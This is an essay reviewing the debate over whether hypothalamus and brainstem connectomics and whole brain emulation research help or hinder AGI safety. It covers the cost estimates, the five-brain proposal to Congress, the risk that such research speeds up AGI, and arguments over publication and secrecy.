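Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex much later. If they work out the cortex first, engineers will have learning algorithms powerful enough for AGI and won't know how to give them good motives. They might want a compassionate AGI but have no idea what to write in its reward function. If the hypothalamus and brainstem come first, that knowledge will be ready when engineers need it, and it won't have helped anyone build a stronger learner in the meantime.

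He thinks the field is moving in the wrong order. By his account, nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. In the brainstem, they look mainly at the parts that connect to those systems, such as the dopamine neurons, so they ask how reward changes a learner and neglect how the brain calculates reward. Regardless of the order, he would like the cortex to remain unexplained for as long as possible, because safety researchers need the time.

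Byrnes argues that if every AGI, safe or not, will need a discovery, someone is bound to publish it before AGI arrives, and publishing it sooner only brings AGI closer. He therefore rejects the common justification for publishing such a discovery, that safe AGI will need it. By contrast, people can build AGI without an account of the reward function behind kindness, so that account will exist in time only if someone sets out to find it. This argument is strong, but it assumes that research on motives can be cleanly separated from research on ability. If Marblestone is right that the brain's many training signals also help it learn, some discoveries about the hypothalamus would speed up AGI too.

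### What a wiring map shows

In 2023 Byrnes used the ordering argument to support connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He argues that a connectome of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. It resembles a language model's weights, from which an engineer would struggle to work out how the developers trained the model. In his view, genes determine the core wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a connectome of those regions shows their innate design.

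Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that specialists carefully describe about ten of them a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. The mouse cortex, by contrast, is already the subject of tens of thousands of papers. A connectome would help researchers choose which steering subsystem groups to study first, but it wouldn't replace careful study of each one.

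A model of the fruit fly gives some evidence that wiring reveals inborn behaviour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how researchers at Berkeley simulated the fly's 140,000 neurons in 2024. Each simulated neuron's firing rate depended on its inputs, the strengths of its connections and whether they excited or inhibited it. When the researchers fed a sugar signal into the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding. Most of the simulated brain was silent, though, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

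The claim that connectomes reveal little about learning is less secure. One map is a snapshot, but comparing maps of trained and untrained animals would show how learning changes the connections, and cheap mapping would make such comparisons affordable. Flourish plans to map cortical columns because it hopes to find the brain's core algorithm. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a publicly funded British project to map the mouse brain and lists better AI among the project's aims, along with understanding memory and disease. Byrnes replies that small laboratory studies have probably already measured anything a whole-brain map could reveal about a column.

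### Five brains in five years

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Marblestone and Payne asked the US Congress for $150 million over five years for a connectomics project that would map five mammal brains and publish the results openly. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and storage, and $100 million would cover running costs.

They chose animals with very different social lives:

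- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- a tree shrew, which is fiercely territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies

Circuits that all five brains share might be basic to mammals, and differences between the brains might help explain why voles bond and tree shrews fight. Mapping several species would also keep researchers from mistaking one animal's peculiarities for a general rule.

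The plan depends on costs falling hugely. Tracing the finest branches of neurons requires a microscope that can resolve details of a few tens of nanometres or less, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Software does the tracing, and people then have to correct it. Wellcome, the British medical charity, estimated in its 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics* that these corrections alone might take 100,000 person-years for one mouse brain. E11 Bio (2024), the non-profit laboratory that Payne runs, attributes more than 95% of the cost to them.

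| Estimate for one mouse brain | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for corrections | up to 17 years |
| Schons | about $100 million | about 5 years |
| Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | about $30 million | 2 years for the first brain |

Schons credits three advances for the lower figures. A gel swells the tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. E11 Bio's protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour, which makes neurons much easier to trace. Google's software has become much better at checking the tracing.

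Even so, $30 million is a forecast. Recent maps of larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the low end of Wellcome's range for corrections. A $30 million budget allows 43 cents per neuron. Payne's laboratory develops the technology and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind it, so they know it well but also have a motive to be optimistic. Their schedule allows an early test of the forecast, because the project would release 10 cubic millimetres, about a fiftieth of a mouse brain, in its first year and the whole male mouse brain by the end of the second.

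One brain is little evidence about a whole species, and only the mouse would have two brains mapped. Voles differ from mice in many ways besides how they bond, and they also differ from one another. Neuroscientists who study bonding usually compare prairie voles with meadow or montane voles, close relatives that don't form lasting pairs, but neither is on the list. Byrnes also suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so he would most like to see a map of the human brain.

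### What the map leaves out

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly forty years but still can't emulate the worm. The diagram, or connectome, lists neurons and synapses but not how the neurons fire, how their connections change with experience, what the non-neuronal cells do, or which hormones are present. Recordings can't easily fill this gap, because the best ones so far cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes.

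The missing chemistry matters most where Byrnes expects the maps to be most useful. The hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can drift past the synapse and act on any cell with the right receptor. Prairie voles and their less faithful relatives differ markedly in where their brains have receptors for two of these messengers, oxytocin and vasopressin. A plain wiring diagram would miss that difference. (Its role is still unsettled, because in 2023 researchers reported that prairie voles bred without the oxytocin receptor form pairs anyway.)

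Marblestone and Payne plan to label the main neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help. Antibodies can mark four to six proteins at a time in expanded tissue, and perhaps twenty over repeated rounds, but each round adds time and cost. Even a well-labelled map would not show which cells produce compassion. Finding them would still require a theory of what to look for and experiments on living animals to test it.

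### The case against emulation research

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, wrote the 2026 forum post that calls whole brain emulation research net harmful. He objects to everything that researchers would have to build first, not to finished emulations. An emulated person would start out with human values, could improve their own mind, and might find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone.

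Emulating a person requires accurate models of many kinds of cell, of how they change over seconds, hours and weeks, and of how all the brain's regions connect. Researchers will finish some of these models long before others, so partial brain emulations will come first. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial emulation, if it captured something that makes brains powerful. AI companies are in the business of turning such pieces into working systems, and Benson-Tilsen expects them to take whatever emulation researchers produce. He concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make real progress will stop in that range.

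Attempts to finish sooner could make this worse. Where researchers can't measure how part of the brain works, they could train a neural network to fill the gap. But finding an algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one people use. The result might behave like the original for 30 seconds, then drift away from human ways of thinking because its learning rule is artificial. AI companies would also learn from this training how to turn an incomplete model of the brain into a capable machine.

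Two apparent ways to make brain emulation safer have drawbacks. Researchers could emulate only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes behind learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be fairly safe but hardly more useful than a language model, because the emulation couldn't form new concepts. Researchers could also copy a brain without trying to understand it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, enlarge it and train it.

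AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but that doesn't refute his argument. He accepts this and attributes it to how little of the brain anyone can yet emulate.

### When the conclusion flips

Whether emulation research does harm on balance depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a project produces a faithful human emulation in time to matter, and *G* the amount by which that would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that AI developers take something useful from its partial results, and *H* the amount by which that would raise the risk. Then

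net benefit = pG − qH

The figures below are invented, with *G*, *H* and the result in percentage points of risk.

| Situation | p | G | q | H | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project probably stalls | 2% | 30 | 30% | 3 | −0.3 |
| A long pause in AGI development gives it time | 10% | 30 | 30% | 5 | +1.5 |
| AGI arrives within a few years anyway | 0.1% | 30 | 30% | 0.2 | −0.03 |

If the project will probably stall, the result turns positive once the project's chance of success passes 3%, and a pause could raise that chance well above 3%. Benson-Tilsen would dispute the pause example, because he thinks new algorithms are one of the main threats to a pause and counts emulation research as a source of them. The result under a pause would be negative again if *H* rose above 10 points. If AGI is only a few years away, emulation research makes almost no difference either way.

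### An older worry

AI safety researchers used to be more hopeful about whole brain emulation. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. People could choose whom to emulate, use what psychologists already know about humans, and run many fast copies to monitor less human AI.

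A workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, came to a different conclusion. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reported the group's best guess that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. They gave AI built from scratch only about a 14% chance of turning out well if it came first, but they expected work on emulation to produce AI loosely based on the brain before it produced an emulation. The deciding consideration was that speeding up this work would probably bring superintelligence sooner. When the forum writer Wei Dai pointed out that the same reasoning would count against speeding up ordinary AI research, Muehlhauser agreed.

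Bostrom developed the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year, he wrote that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. By neuromorphic AI he meant AI that borrows the brain's principles, whatever chips it runs on.

The book adds that a world with emulations would still have to survive the later arrival of AI. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of causing disaster if it comes first. Suppose also that emulations have a 20% chance of doing so, and that AI built afterwards with their help has a 30% chance. The total risk on the emulation route is then

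0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

That is slightly better than 50%. But if three out of four attempts at emulation instead led to brain-inspired AI with a 60% risk, the average risk would be 56%, and trying would be a mistake. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone very pessimistic about making AI safe and not very worried about brain-inspired AI or the second transition.

Shorter forecasts for AGI revived interest in emulation. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) set three conditions for speeding it up as a safety strategy: AGI must not be too close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and doing so must not create other dangers. More than sixty people, including Payne and Benson-Tilsen, attended the next year's workshop, which Naveen Rao describes in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024).

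### Replies to Benson-Tilsen

One reader answered that AI companies already make rapid progress without insights from the brain, so leaks would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen objected that emulation can rescue humanity only if a human brain can do something important that AI still can't, and a project that puts this ability into a computer makes it available to others.

The same reader doubted that copying neurons would teach anyone how intelligence works, since engineers can inspect every number in a language model and still have no theory of what it does. This is a fair reply to the fear that a scan would reveal the brain's algorithms. It is a weaker reply to the fear that somebody would enlarge and train a copied piece of cortex without understanding it, because developers already do this with language models.

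This reader would start with flies and mice, because an emulated mouse won't take over the world and researchers can check whether it behaves like a real one. Benson-Tilsen worries more about what someone else could make by scaling up the mouse's cortex. Another reader noted that some promising methods for imaging living brains reach only the outer few millimetres or centimetres. If so, emulations based on those recordings would capture the cortex before the deeper regions that produce drives, which is the order Byrnes wants to avoid. Connectomics doesn't have this bias, because researchers slice up a dead brain and can reach every part of it.

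Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about emulation as a goal, but defends connectomics. He considers his ideal connectome project very unlikely to bring AGI closer and fairly likely to teach people something important about making it safe. He thinks safety researchers should require a large benefit before accepting any risk of speeding up AGI, but should not rule out such risks entirely. Benson-Tilsen compares this to shopping on a used car lot. He thinks a worthwhile trade probably exists, but that too many people have accepted a small speed-up in return for a promised gain in safety, and that funders have been bad at telling which promises were sound.

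They also disagree about what safety requires. Benson-Tilsen suspects that research on reward functions is safe to publish partly because it avoids the hard question of what keeps a mind's values stable as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes thinks that requiring an answer to this question sets too high a standard, since each generation hands the world to children whose decisions it can't foresee, and people still try to raise them well. Benson-Tilsen replies that children come with human minds, whereas an AGI's designers have to create the whole mind.

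Their disagreement comes partly from their forecasts. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely to be over twenty years away than under, so he thinks a lot of time could be lost. Byrnes thinks under twenty years is somewhat more likely.

### Too late to matter?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post by Schons, argues that emulation will arrive too late to help. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s or decades later. Superintelligent AI could shorten the wait but not eliminate it. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and researchers would have to test the method on at least one mouse before scanning a person. Schons estimates that the whole process would take about six months at best, and probably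 more than a year.

The post also estimates how much sooner AGI would come if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research. It supposes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The range is 0.2 to 4 days. The benefit is also small. By the post's estimate, the same money would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points, nearly all of it in a scenario where a worldwide ban on further AI development lasts long enough for emulations to help.

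These calculations come largely from appendices written by the AI model Claude, and their weakness is the 3% figure. It reflects neuroscience's past contributions, while Benson-Tilsen worries about a project that gets much further than any before it. The post also considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. That raises the 3% to 10% and the result to about two and a half days, but the calculation still assumes that every dollar spent on neuroscience is equally likely to fund the breakthrough.

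Timing is also a problem for the five-brain project. If it began in 2027, it would finish in 2032, well after the earliest forecasts for AGI. Byrnes answers that slow projects have to start early. He imagines a rough human connectome in 2040 or 2050, followed by years of interpretation. This work would still be useful if AGI took that long to arrive or governments delayed it.

### Can researchers keep findings to themselves?

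Benson-Tilsen thinks it is implausible, though possible in theory, that a single secret project could go all the way to a human emulation without releasing anything. The work would take many years and many kinds of experts, people would change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and rivals who learned only that a method works would know where to look. Byrnes has considered a less demanding scenario, in which a complete human connectome is already on a hard drive when researchers come to understand the cortex. Emulation might then arrive at about the same time as brain-like AGI, and with very good secrecy and luck, emulations might exist for a few years before brain-like AGI does. He lists several reasons emulation might take years longer, including that a connectome may not contain everything an emulation needs.

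Keeping the map secret would also defeat the purpose of public funding. Marblestone and Payne want the government to pay because an open map is a public good, and no company could profit enough from it to produce it. They propose letting outside users rent the equipment in the fifth year, and they promote the maps as a guide to designing energy-efficient chips. A funder who shared Byrnes's concerns could, for example, ask the project to map the hypothalamus and brainstem first, or to release those maps before the cortex's. This would do little to slow safety research, but it would frustrate scientists who study how the regions work together.

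Individual researchers have more control. They can decline to publish an idea about how the cortex learns, or describe a safety problem without explaining how to build a system that has it. Benson-Tilsen co-wrote a well-known 2016 paper on reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, and now thinks it probably shouldn't have been published. But Byrnes thinks that if researchers withheld everything with even the faintest chance of speeding up AGI, they couldn't publish any safety research.

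### Should safety-minded researchers stay away?

Some people with a neuroscience background have wondered whether they should avoid brain-inspired AI altogether. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a discovery equally useful to both groups will probably do more for capabilities. The usual reply is that if AGI is going to be brain-like, safety researchers should study that possibility before the rest of the field notices it. They can also assume that some brain-like method exists and work on its dangers without helping to find it.

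One researcher staying away would not stop the research, because companies such as Flourish will hire other people. But fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, so one unusually able person could make a real difference to it. Good intentions are not much protection. Byrnes complains that many researchers developing new and more powerful kinds of AI sincerely describe their work as safety research, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". The question a researcher chooses matters more than the field. A neuroscientist who studies how the hypothalamus produces loneliness is much less likely to speed up AGI than one who studies how the cortex learns from a single example.

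### Patients

Slowing neuroscience would also delay treatments. Marblestone and Payne write that researchers increasingly attribute autism, schizophrenia, major depression and binge eating to subtle differences in long-range wiring, in brains that otherwise look normal. They think treatments aimed at particular circuits will be hard to find without a map of healthy wiring. Mapping one healthy mouse won't be enough. Wellcome recommends adding many smaller samples in which researchers have also recorded activity or labelled molecules, so the falling price of mapping may matter more for medicine than the first complete map.

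Medicine and AI safety would mostly benefit from the same research on the hypothalamus. Scientists understand its hunger circuits unusually well because of obesity research, and the newer weight-loss drugs already target the region. Circuits for loneliness or parental care have received less medical funding, although they are closer to what Byrnes wants to understand.

The conflict is sharper for research on the cortex, because studies of epilepsy, dementia or stroke recovery may also reveal how neurons learn. Benson-Tilsen would let most of this research continue. He opposes only work that noticeably reduces the protection people now get from not knowing the brain's algorithms, and he thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to do that soon. Funders could apply the same distinction by continuing to pay for research on diseases of the cortex and declining projects whose stated aim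 is to extract its learning algorithm.
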